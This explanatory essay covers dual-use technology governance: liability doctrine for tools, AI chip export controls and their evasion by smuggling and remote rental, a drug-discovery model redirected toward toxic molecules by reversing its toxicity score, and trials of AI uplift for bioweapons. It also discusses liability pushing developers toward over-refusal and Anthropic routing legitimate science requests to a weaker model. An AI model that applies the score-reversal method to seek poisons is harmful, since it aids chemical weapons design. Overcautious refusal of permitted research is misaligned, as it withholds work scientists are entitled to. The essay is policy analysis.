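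The DVD lock used a 40-bit key, the length that American export rules favoured at the time. In 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen and others released a program that unscrambled the discs, and copies of it soon spread across the internet. People who wanted to copy films could then do so, but the law still restrained people who wanted to make a backup or play their own discs on an unlicensed system.

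Music companies caused more serious damage. In October 2005 the security researcher Mark Russinovich discovered that some Sony BMG music CDs installed hidden software on customers' computers. To prevent its removal, the software hid every file whose name began with a particular string of characters. Malware authors soon hid their own files by starting the names with the same string. Sony BMG recalled the discs, but they had already exposed paying customers to intruders, a risk that people who downloaded the same songs illegally had not faced.

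### Software that nobody could switch off

Sony, Grokster and Cox were companies that could stop supplying a product. Tornado Cash was partly a set of programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain, where many computers run the same code and keep a shared record of payments that anyone can trace. Tornado Cash hid the link between payer and recipient by pooling deposits of equal size. A depositor received a secret code and could later withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving mathematically that the code matched one of the deposits, without revealing which. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or stop the main programs.

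Some people used Tornado Cash to keep their salaries or donations private, and North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, which barred Americans from using it even for lawful purposes. Six users sued. In November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The statute allowed the Treasury to block foreign "property", and the court held that programs nobody could own, alter or keep others from using were not property. The court acknowledged the danger from hackers but left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

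Prosecutors pursued the developers separately. At Roman Storm's trial in New York in 2025, they argued that he and his partners ran a business around the programs, including the website most people used to reach them, and kept profiting after learning that criminals were customers. Storm's lawyers said he had built a privacy tool and could not control who used it. On 6 August the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Two weeks later a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime, and that the department would not bring new licensing charges over truly decentralised software. Storm asked the judge to overturn his conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought a second trial on the undecided charges.

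In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. It rejected the argument that the developers were not responsible because the software ran independently. The developers had chosen to give up control of the programs. If loss of control were always a defence, it would reward developers for releasing dangerous software in a form that no one could stop.

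### Why other uses should matter

In the abstract of their conference paper *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann and the technology researcher David Gray Widder ask why the existence of other uses should override the fact that some uses are harmful, a question mostly left unaddressed in these cases. A company that supplies something harmful would ordinarily have to answer for it, and it is not obvious why also supplying something useful should remove that responsibility. They report finding six factors that explain when the appeal to a technology's generality is persuasive, and they apply these to generative AI, but the abstract does not name the factors.

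The court decisions suggest that a seller's liability depends partly on how much it can know and control about customers' use of its product. Three reasons weighed against holding Sony liable for the Betamax video recorder: liability would have burdened people who recorded baseball games, Sony could not know what any particular buyer recorded, and it could not intervene after the sale. Only the first reason follows from the recorder's many uses, while the other two follow from how Sony sold it. A rental company that could watch every recording and stop the tape would have had a much weaker defense, even though its machines had just as many uses.

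### An AI developer under these tests

That imaginary rental company resembles a company that trains an AI model, runs it on its own servers, monitors requests and charges for use. The model has substantial lawful uses, so it passes the *Sony* test. The AI company also passes the *Grokster* test if it forbids misuse and does not advertise to wrongdoers. An app sold for making fake nude pictures of strangers might fail both tests.

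*Cox* appears to help the developer further. The law firm Knobbe Martens noted in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* that the ruling could affect generative AI services. On the majority's reasoning, a developer is not contributorily liable for copyright infringement merely because it knows that some customers infringe. But the majority described internet providers as having limited knowledge of how customers use their services and no direct control over that use. An AI developer may have a record of each request and can refuse it or close the account. Under Sotomayor's approach, Cox avoided liability because of a gap in its knowledge, and that gap would be much smaller for a developer whose staff had flagged an account for repeated fraud and kept serving it.

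A separate doctrine, vicarious liability, applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and could have stopped it. The appeals court rejected this claim against Cox because it found that Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement. A developer that charges by the amount of text generated earns something from each harmful request, but a court might still want evidence that the opportunity to infringe attracted customers.

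The cases about machines and connections fit AI least well when the model itself produces the harmful material. In *Sony*, the Court distinguished the recorder from an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur*. The film's producer was held liable in 1911 because he had supplied the work, not just the means of copying it. A model that writes out a copyrighted song is in some ways more like the film producer than the recorder. A court might therefore hold the developer directly liable without considering secondary liability.

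Criminal law also requires more than knowledge in most cases. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ad site, rewrote prostitution ads and coached advertisers on evading its rules, and several executives were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. According to the guide, courts look at how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company built its business around them. A general chatbot treats customers alike, as FedEx did, but can give help as detailed as Backpage's. Because software writes the answer, the detail is weaker evidence of what anyone at the company intended.

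### Rulings and statutes since 2025

Early rulings on AI have not settled whether companies are liable for what users do with their tools. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York let newspapers pursue contributory-infringement claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, partly because the newspapers had plausibly alleged that the companies knew or had reason to know of users' infringement. *Cox* has since weakened any claim that depends on knowledge alone. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced, rather than the users who had typed simple prompts, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for the model's design. OpenAI could still appeal.

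*Cox* does not limit lawsuits over negligence or defective products, which fall outside copyright. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, but that case concerned a chatbot's alleged harm to its own user, not a user's misuse of the chatbot.

Legislators have chosen different standards. A Texas law in force since January 2026 is close to *Grokster*. It forbids developing an AI system with the intent to encourage violence, self-harm or crime, and protects a defendant when another person uses its system in a forbidden way. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines for violations, but does not make them liable for what users do. Another 2025 California law is closer to the rule that *Cox* rejected,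 because it creates a presumption against companies that continue to supply a deepfake pornography service more than 30 days after receiving evidence about it.

The European Union relies more on product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to software, including AI systems, newly marketed from 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury or certain other losses because of a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability merely because a third party's act also contributed to the harm, so a criminal's misuse would not automatically protect a developer. The victim would still have to show that the product was defective, for instance because it lacked safeguards that people were entitled to expect. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

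Supporters of developer liability argue that it places responsibility on the party best able to prevent harm. An American appeals court reasoned this way in 1963 when it held a chain of shops liable for bootleg records sold by a business operating inside them, because the chain had the power to police that business. Victims of AI-assisted fraud often cannot find the fraudster, and a developer that bears none of the losses has less reason to spend on safeguards. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* predicts that AI may well break the protection from liability that American software makers have had for decades.

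One argument against holding developers liable is that misuse is hard to foresee. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that a developer of general-purpose AI cannot foresee many of its eventual uses, and that other companies often adapt the model before anyone uses it. The EU's AI Act addresses such adaptation by treating a company that substantially modifies a deployed system as its provider. Liability could also lead developers to make their models refuse too much, since developers would pay damages for a harmful answer but lose little by withholding a useful one. If liability depended on specific knowledge, as Sotomayor proposed, a company could reduce its exposure by monitoring less. A duty to take reasonable care would avoid that incentive, because a court could treat the failure to monitor as careless.

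Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators should mostly leave new technologies to existing general law. He warns that special rules tend to favour established companies, which help write them and can afford to comply. His argument is a reason to be wary of new AI statutes, but under the general law he defends, developers would still have to compensate people they wrongfully harm.

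Negligence law seems the best fit for hosted models. A court can consider what the developer knew, what it could have done and how much a safeguard would have burdened legitimate users. The *Sony* test leaves out all three. But even a well-designed liability rule works mainly through the threat of damages. That threat is weak against a developer whose model could cause more harm than the company is worth, and it does nothing to stop a foreign government from building its own model.

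## Export controls on supercomputers and AI chips

A foreign government that trains its own AI model does not have to worry about paying damages, but it needs computing power. Because the same processor can run a weather forecast or simulate a nuclear explosion, exporting countries have limited how much computing power each buyer may have rather than trying to limit which programs the buyer may run.

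### Speed limits from the Cold War to 2006

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export bans through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members kept lists of dual-use goods that companies could not sell to the Soviet bloc without a licence. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, dates the problem of controlling supercomputer exports to the mid-1970s, when the American company Cray Research began selling the machines. Japanese companies followed in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the United States and Japan negotiated a plan to control exports. The plan worked for a few years because the machines were huge, few existed, and buyers needed the maker's engineers to keep them running.

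Governments worried mainly about nuclear weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and that a simulated explosion is only as accurate as the real test data behind it. Fast computers therefore help most when a country has already tested a bomb and wants to improve it with fewer tests that others could detect.

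Regulators measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The first Bush administration agreed with Japan to apply safeguards above 195 MTOPS, but by 1993 that limit was restricting sales of ordinary engineering workstations. The Clinton administration raised the threshold for a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS that autumn. From January 1996, civilian buyers in China or Russia could import machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military buyers faced a limit of 2,000. In August 2000 a single limit of 28,000 replaced both, and in January 2002 the president announced a rise to 190,000, nearly a thousand times the 195 MTOPS limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times that early limit.

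Buyers could also link cheap machines together. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), auditors working for Congress reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The auditors called the control system ineffective for this reason. But officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told them that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a single fast machine.

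The limits rose partly because ordinary computers overtook them and partly because officials relied on industry forecasts. Officials set the 28,000 MTOPS limit just above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor computer that manufacturers expected to sell widely in early 2001. A study for the government had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report to Congress considered only 22. The government later raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS before the machines used to justify the change had arrived. Industry had forecast that ten companies would soon sell a new type of server in large numbers, but according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one of the ten was making it by May of that year.

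The distinction between civilian and military buyers was hard to enforce. Reports emerged in 1997 that American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. In 2002, auditors found that the United States could not monitor how buyers in countries such as China used many of the computers it exported. CoCom had dissolved in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a voluntary forum whose members agree on what to control but make their own licensing decisions. They later added some hacking software to the control lists.

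In 2006 American regulators abandoned the MTOPS formula. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), published in the Federal Register, explains that MTOPS gave credit for arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors by then did in bulk for video and sound. Counting this arithmetic could overstate a machine's usefulness for science by a factor of two, and the regulators saw no security benefit in it. AI models turned out to run very well on short numbers, and the present formula counts that arithmetic again.

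### How the current rule scores a chip

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences, imposed controls on advanced chips bound for China. It cited China's policy of using civilian technology to modernise its armed forces. KPMG (2022) listed weapons design, military decision-making and the surveillance of persecuted ethnic minorities among the uses that concerned the agency.

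The rule assigns each chip a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of an AI model's computation. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The score is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. A chip can usually handle numbers of half the length about twice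 as fast, so multiplying by length gives it about the same score at either length.

Nvidia rates its H100 AI chip at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia often advertises double that speed, which assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, but the rule does not count this shortcut. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs about 296 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 2,370. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100.

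A manufacturer could evade a limit on TPP alone by selling many small chips in place of a large one, so the rule also uses density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 needs a licence for China if its density is at least 1.6, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs one if its density is at least 3.2. The H20's circuits cover about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. The chip was almost certainly designed to avoid the licence requirement, since its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density is just under 3.2.

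TPP does not account for memory. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them, and the H20 fetches them slightly faster than the H100. The H20 was therefore good for running large models, though poor for training them. The rule controls fast memory when it is sold separately, but not when it is packaged with a processor.

Some consumer products also reach the new threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale in the same month as the 2022 rule, scores about 5,300. The new rule makes an exception for such cards, with more lenient treatment for chips that their makers did not design or market for data centres. Controls that were first based on raw speed therefore came to depend on the maker's purpose as well, much as the Supreme Court's decision did in *Grokster*.

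### From the first chip rule to the H200

The 2022 version of the rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but did AI arithmetic as fast as its restricted chips. A year later, BIS removed the test of connection speed and added the density limits in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new rule.

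In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the system to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered chips and the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control* explains that the framework sorted countries into tiers and measured their allocations in total processing performance (TPP). Close allies could buy freely, China and other embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and most other countries each had an allowance of 790 million TPP through the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but for 18 months it introduced no comparable replacement.

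Policy on China changed direction twice. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that the H20 would now need a licence, and the company wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the licensed sales. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. This chip has more memory than the H100 and does arithmetic at the same speed, which puts its score at more than three times the threshold.

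Under the rule that followed in January 2026, officials judged each H200 licence application individually instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, buyers had to screen their own customers, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Three unnamed people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said he also pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

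Nvidia argued that banning sales would hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. That is plausible, but only if Beijing lets the American chips in. China has restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to buy domestic processors, and in November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly sales to China of its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, and said it had stopped shipping them (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The company gave no reason. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned in China.

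### Why computing power looks governable

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues made the general case for this kind of control in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that computing power has four properties that data, algorithms and trained models lack. It is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s use about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas anyone who has a file can copy it. It is quantifiable, for example with the TPP formula. Its supply is also concentrated, because Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print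 their finest features.

A government can use these properties to see who is building large AI systems and to influence who gets to build them. This argument is stronger for big clusters than for single crates of chips, but much of the evidence since 2022 is about such crates.

### Smuggling, rental, efficiency and Chinese chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range suggests that chips in transit are hard to detect. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, partly by relabelling them with the name of an invented company. On the same day, Trump announced that he had approved H200 sales.

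In November 2026, The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* described a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Blackwell chips. Even if the finding holds up, it does not show where the chips were. The developers may have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips abroad.

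For years, Chinese companies found it easier to rent AI chips than to buy them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The arrangement looked legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that the rules did not cover "providing computational capacity", because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited providing this service to Chinese companies, which surprised many in the industry.

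A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company, and it formally repeals most of the diffusion rule. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

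Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) noted. Efficiency gains make that a larger allowance than it sounds. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the main training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. A cluster of 750 could do the same work in about five months, not counting earlier failed experiments. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality halves roughly every eight months. After two years at that rate, a given number of chips could do training that once needed eight times as many, and a fixed threshold would become outdated about as quickly as the MTOPS limits did.

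But developers with more chips benefit from the same discoveries, so efficiency gains lower the cost of last year's model without closing the gap between the leading developers and those with fewer chips. Companies also need chips to serve customers after training. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

Chinese factories have had trouble making enough AI chips to replace imports. ASML has never had permission to sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, so China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, makes advanced chips with older machines, more slowly and with more waste. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei planned a large increase for 2026, but the shipment of H200s held in Hong Kong was three times Kessler's estimate for 2025, and each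 H200 is faster than Huawei's main chip.

Some of Huawei's chips contained parts from Taiwan. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after investigators found a chip that matched Sophgo's design inside a Huawei processor. Manufacturers can see a chip's circuits but not who will eventually buy it, so BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring them to presume that an advanced chip is restricted. The presumption is lifted if an approved designer vouches for the chip's score, or if the manufacturer or an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the limit is higher in later years for some chips). Control of the supply chain appears to be the most durable of the four properties, but it also gives China its strongest reason to build its own.

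Overall, the controls seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers without cutting off their access. They hinder a company that wants 100,000 chips more than one that wants 1,000.

### Checking where chips are and who rents them

Some American legislators want chips to report their own location. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require a location check on exported AI chips within six months and require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

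A check of this kind can work without satellite positioning. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A smuggler cannot make the reply travel faster, but can disconnect the chip or try to extract the key and answer from a computer in Singapore. A missing reply gives an inspector a reason to visit, but does not reveal where the chip went.

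Nvidia opposed compulsory mechanisms, arguing in August 2025 that hidden controls in chips would help hackers and hostile governments, and comparing the idea to the Clipper chip. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor, and had mentioned the American proposals. The Clipper comparison is apt for a remote off switch, because anyone who stole access to one could shut down hospitals and banks. It is weaker for a location check, since a signed reply exposes none of the user's data and disables nothing. Owners may reasonably fear that a channel built for one purpose will later be used for others, or that reports about their chips will reveal commercial secrets such as how much computing they do. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional location software, which addresses part of the privacy objection but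 will not catch customers who intend to smuggle chips.

Location checks also cannot prevent remote rental, because the chip stays in place while the customer uses it from elsewhere. The November 2026 rule relies on customer checks instead. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter should keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its customers, including whether Chinese companies own them indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. Banks have long used similar checks against money laundering, and shell companies often evade them. Customers with no connection to China will also have to disclose their ownership. Because the threshold applies to one data centre or a linked group, a company could try to avoid it by renting from several unconnected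 ones, although splitting a training run between them would slow it down.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. The bill will lapse if it is still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

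### Choosing users instead of uses

Export controls are based on the inseparability claim. BIS has not asked Nvidia for a chip that trains only harmless models, because nobody could make one. The agency rejects the balance claim for particular buyers. A Shanghai hospital that wants to train a model to read scans faces the same limit as a weapons laboratory. The controls don't limit how many H100s a fraudster in Ohio can rent.

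Selecting by nationality is crude, but if the Chinese government can direct civilian companies to help its army, as BIS believes, the location of a company's headquarters may be a better guide to eventual use than what the company declares. The MTOPS rules of 1996 tried to separate civilian from military buyers, but inspectors could not verify the difference. Selecting by nationality also restricts many users who would have done nothing harmful.

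The November rule makes one exception based on use, for commercial recommender systems such as the software that suggests products to online shoppers. These systems run on the same chips as language models and rely on much the same multiplication of large tables of numbers, so the hardware cannot enforce the exception. A data-centre operator would have to trust the customer's description or monitor what the customer runs, and monitoring would worry most businesses.

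Whoever controls the supply chooses the users, and so far that has mostly been the American president. Washington restricted the H20 and then lifted the restriction within four months, although the chip had not changed. The diffusion rule would have limited Poland and Switzerland to a national allowance of chips, although nobody had accused either country of misusing them. Even a consistent policy would control only who trains a large model. If the developer then publishes the model's parameters, people excluded by the controls can download them and run the model on far fewer chips than training required.

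## A drug-discovery model made to seek toxic molecules

Export controls make it harder to train the largest AI models, but some models with dangerous uses need very little computing power. In 2021 Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, of the small American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, took a program they had built to find medicines and made it look for poisons instead. It ran on one of the company's servers and produced about 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours.

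The company got the idea from a conference invitation to speak about the misuse of AI in drug discovery. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps to run the conference, which covers how new science might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors admitted in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 that they had never considered such misuse. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) write in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that this is common because researchers begin a project with its benefits in mind.

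### Changing one sign

A program of this kind has two main parts. A generator proposes molecules, and a set of predictors estimates the properties of each one from its structure, using patterns learned from measurements of existing molecules. The program combines the estimates into a score, the generator makes more proposals like the ones that scored well, and the cycle repeats. Normally the score rewards predicted medical activity and penalises predicted toxicity. In simplified form:

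medicine score = activity − toxicity

Urbina and Ekins rewarded both:

reversed score = activity + toxicity

Suppose candidate A has a predicted activity of 0.8 and a predicted toxicity of 0.1, while candidate B has 0.6 and 0.9. The medicine score subtracts toxicity from activity, giving 0.7 for A and −0.3 for B, so the program searches for molecules like A. The reversed score adds toxicity instead, giving 0.9 for A and 1.5 for B, so the program searches for molecules like B. The predictions are the same under both scores. The real score was more complicated, and the authors withheld its details.

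*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of methods for designing cancer drugs, describes such programs as "indifferent to the sign of the objective". The review adds that the experiment showed how easy the redirection was, but not that the resulting molecules were toxic.

Chemists can use a predictor to avoid lethal molecules only if it can identify them, and someone seeking lethal molecules could use the same predictions. Any improvement in the predictor therefore serves both purposes. This strongly supports the inseparability claim, at least for the predictor. The complete program is less neutral, because its score determines which molecules it searches for.

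A company can also keep the two uses apart by controlling the score. If it runs the program on its own servers, customers can request medicines but cannot change the sign. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) suggests that such a service could block molecules above a set level of predicted toxicity, log what each user receives, and make exceptions for approved researchers who study antidotes. Urbina and his co-authors proposed similar limits on access, including waiting lists that, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, would give providers time to check users' credentials. But they had built their program from methods and data similar to what was already public, so a skilled person could build another. Anderljung and Hazell accept this but argue that reducing the number of people able to do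 harm is still useful.

### From a list to a weapon

Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules, and the researchers did not check whether a chemist could make them. The toxicity figures were estimates, which tend to be least reliable for molecules unlike the predictor's training data, and the new molecules were quite unlike it. The list did include several known chemical warfare agents that were absent from the training data, so the search found at least some real poisons. It is unknown how many of the others would be as toxic as predicted.

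New poisons may also be less useful to an attacker than they sound. Brackmann and colleagues point out that making an older agent by a known method is easier than working out how to make a new one. The Aum Shinrikyo cult, which attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, used an agent that chemists had known for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still cover a new agent, because it bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Urbina and his co-authors were more worried about enforcement, because officials watch for particular ingredients and a new agent might not need them.

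*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) divides a chemical attack into steps. An attacker has to choose a method, design or select an agent, obtain ingredients and equipment, make the agent, test it and deploy it, and each step requires some expertise or resources. The drug-discovery program helped only with design. AI would increase the danger much more if it also helped with the practical steps, where beginners are likely to fail.

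### A trial with 153 novices

General chatbots can answer questions about laboratory work and score well on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the chatbots' safety classifiers (software that detects dangerous requests) turned off.

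The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, but the virus they used was harmless. The researchers gave them goals without instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. Because the comparison group could use the internet, the trial measured something close to marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

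Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is weak evidence that AI either helped or hindered. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

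Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. The estimate also calls for caution because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial.

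The AI group showed signs of a modest benefit. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the chatbots often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use, and a novice may not know enough to notice. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

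The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virus-builders within eight weeks, but weak evidence of exactly how much they helped. Participants were given a stocked laboratory, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, but they could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, which made it harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models and users' skills continue to improve.

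### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 assessments concerned newer models and more capable users. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June, covers a model that the company offers in two forms. Fable 5 is available to the public with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 goes to a small number of trusted partners with some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic judged that the underlying model had reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".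 In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the thresholds for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. It judged that the less capable Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

These findings and the trial concern different models and partly different people, so they may not conflict. A well-resourced group may already have a laboratory and trained staff who can recognise a wrong answer, so a chatbot's mistakes would hinder it less. The trial did not study such groups, but it did show that high scores on written tests can overstate how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory. That is a reason for caution about the CB-1 finding if it rests mainly on such tests.

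Anthropic was also assessing its own product. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the September decision, noted that the newest automated CB-2 test known to MCNAIR had first appeared in May, with an earlier model. Tests can become too easy as models improve, so the lack of a newer one makes it harder to tell how close Mythos 5.1 is to the threshold. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models and some experienced participants would help settle the question.

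Anthropic's caution also restricts legitimate users. HLTH (2026) reported that many biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said that Fable 5 could complete a complex research task in gene therapy, so some of the scientists who would gain most from it may be unable to use it fully. Anderljung and Hazell call this kind of problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

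### Screening orders and controlling materials

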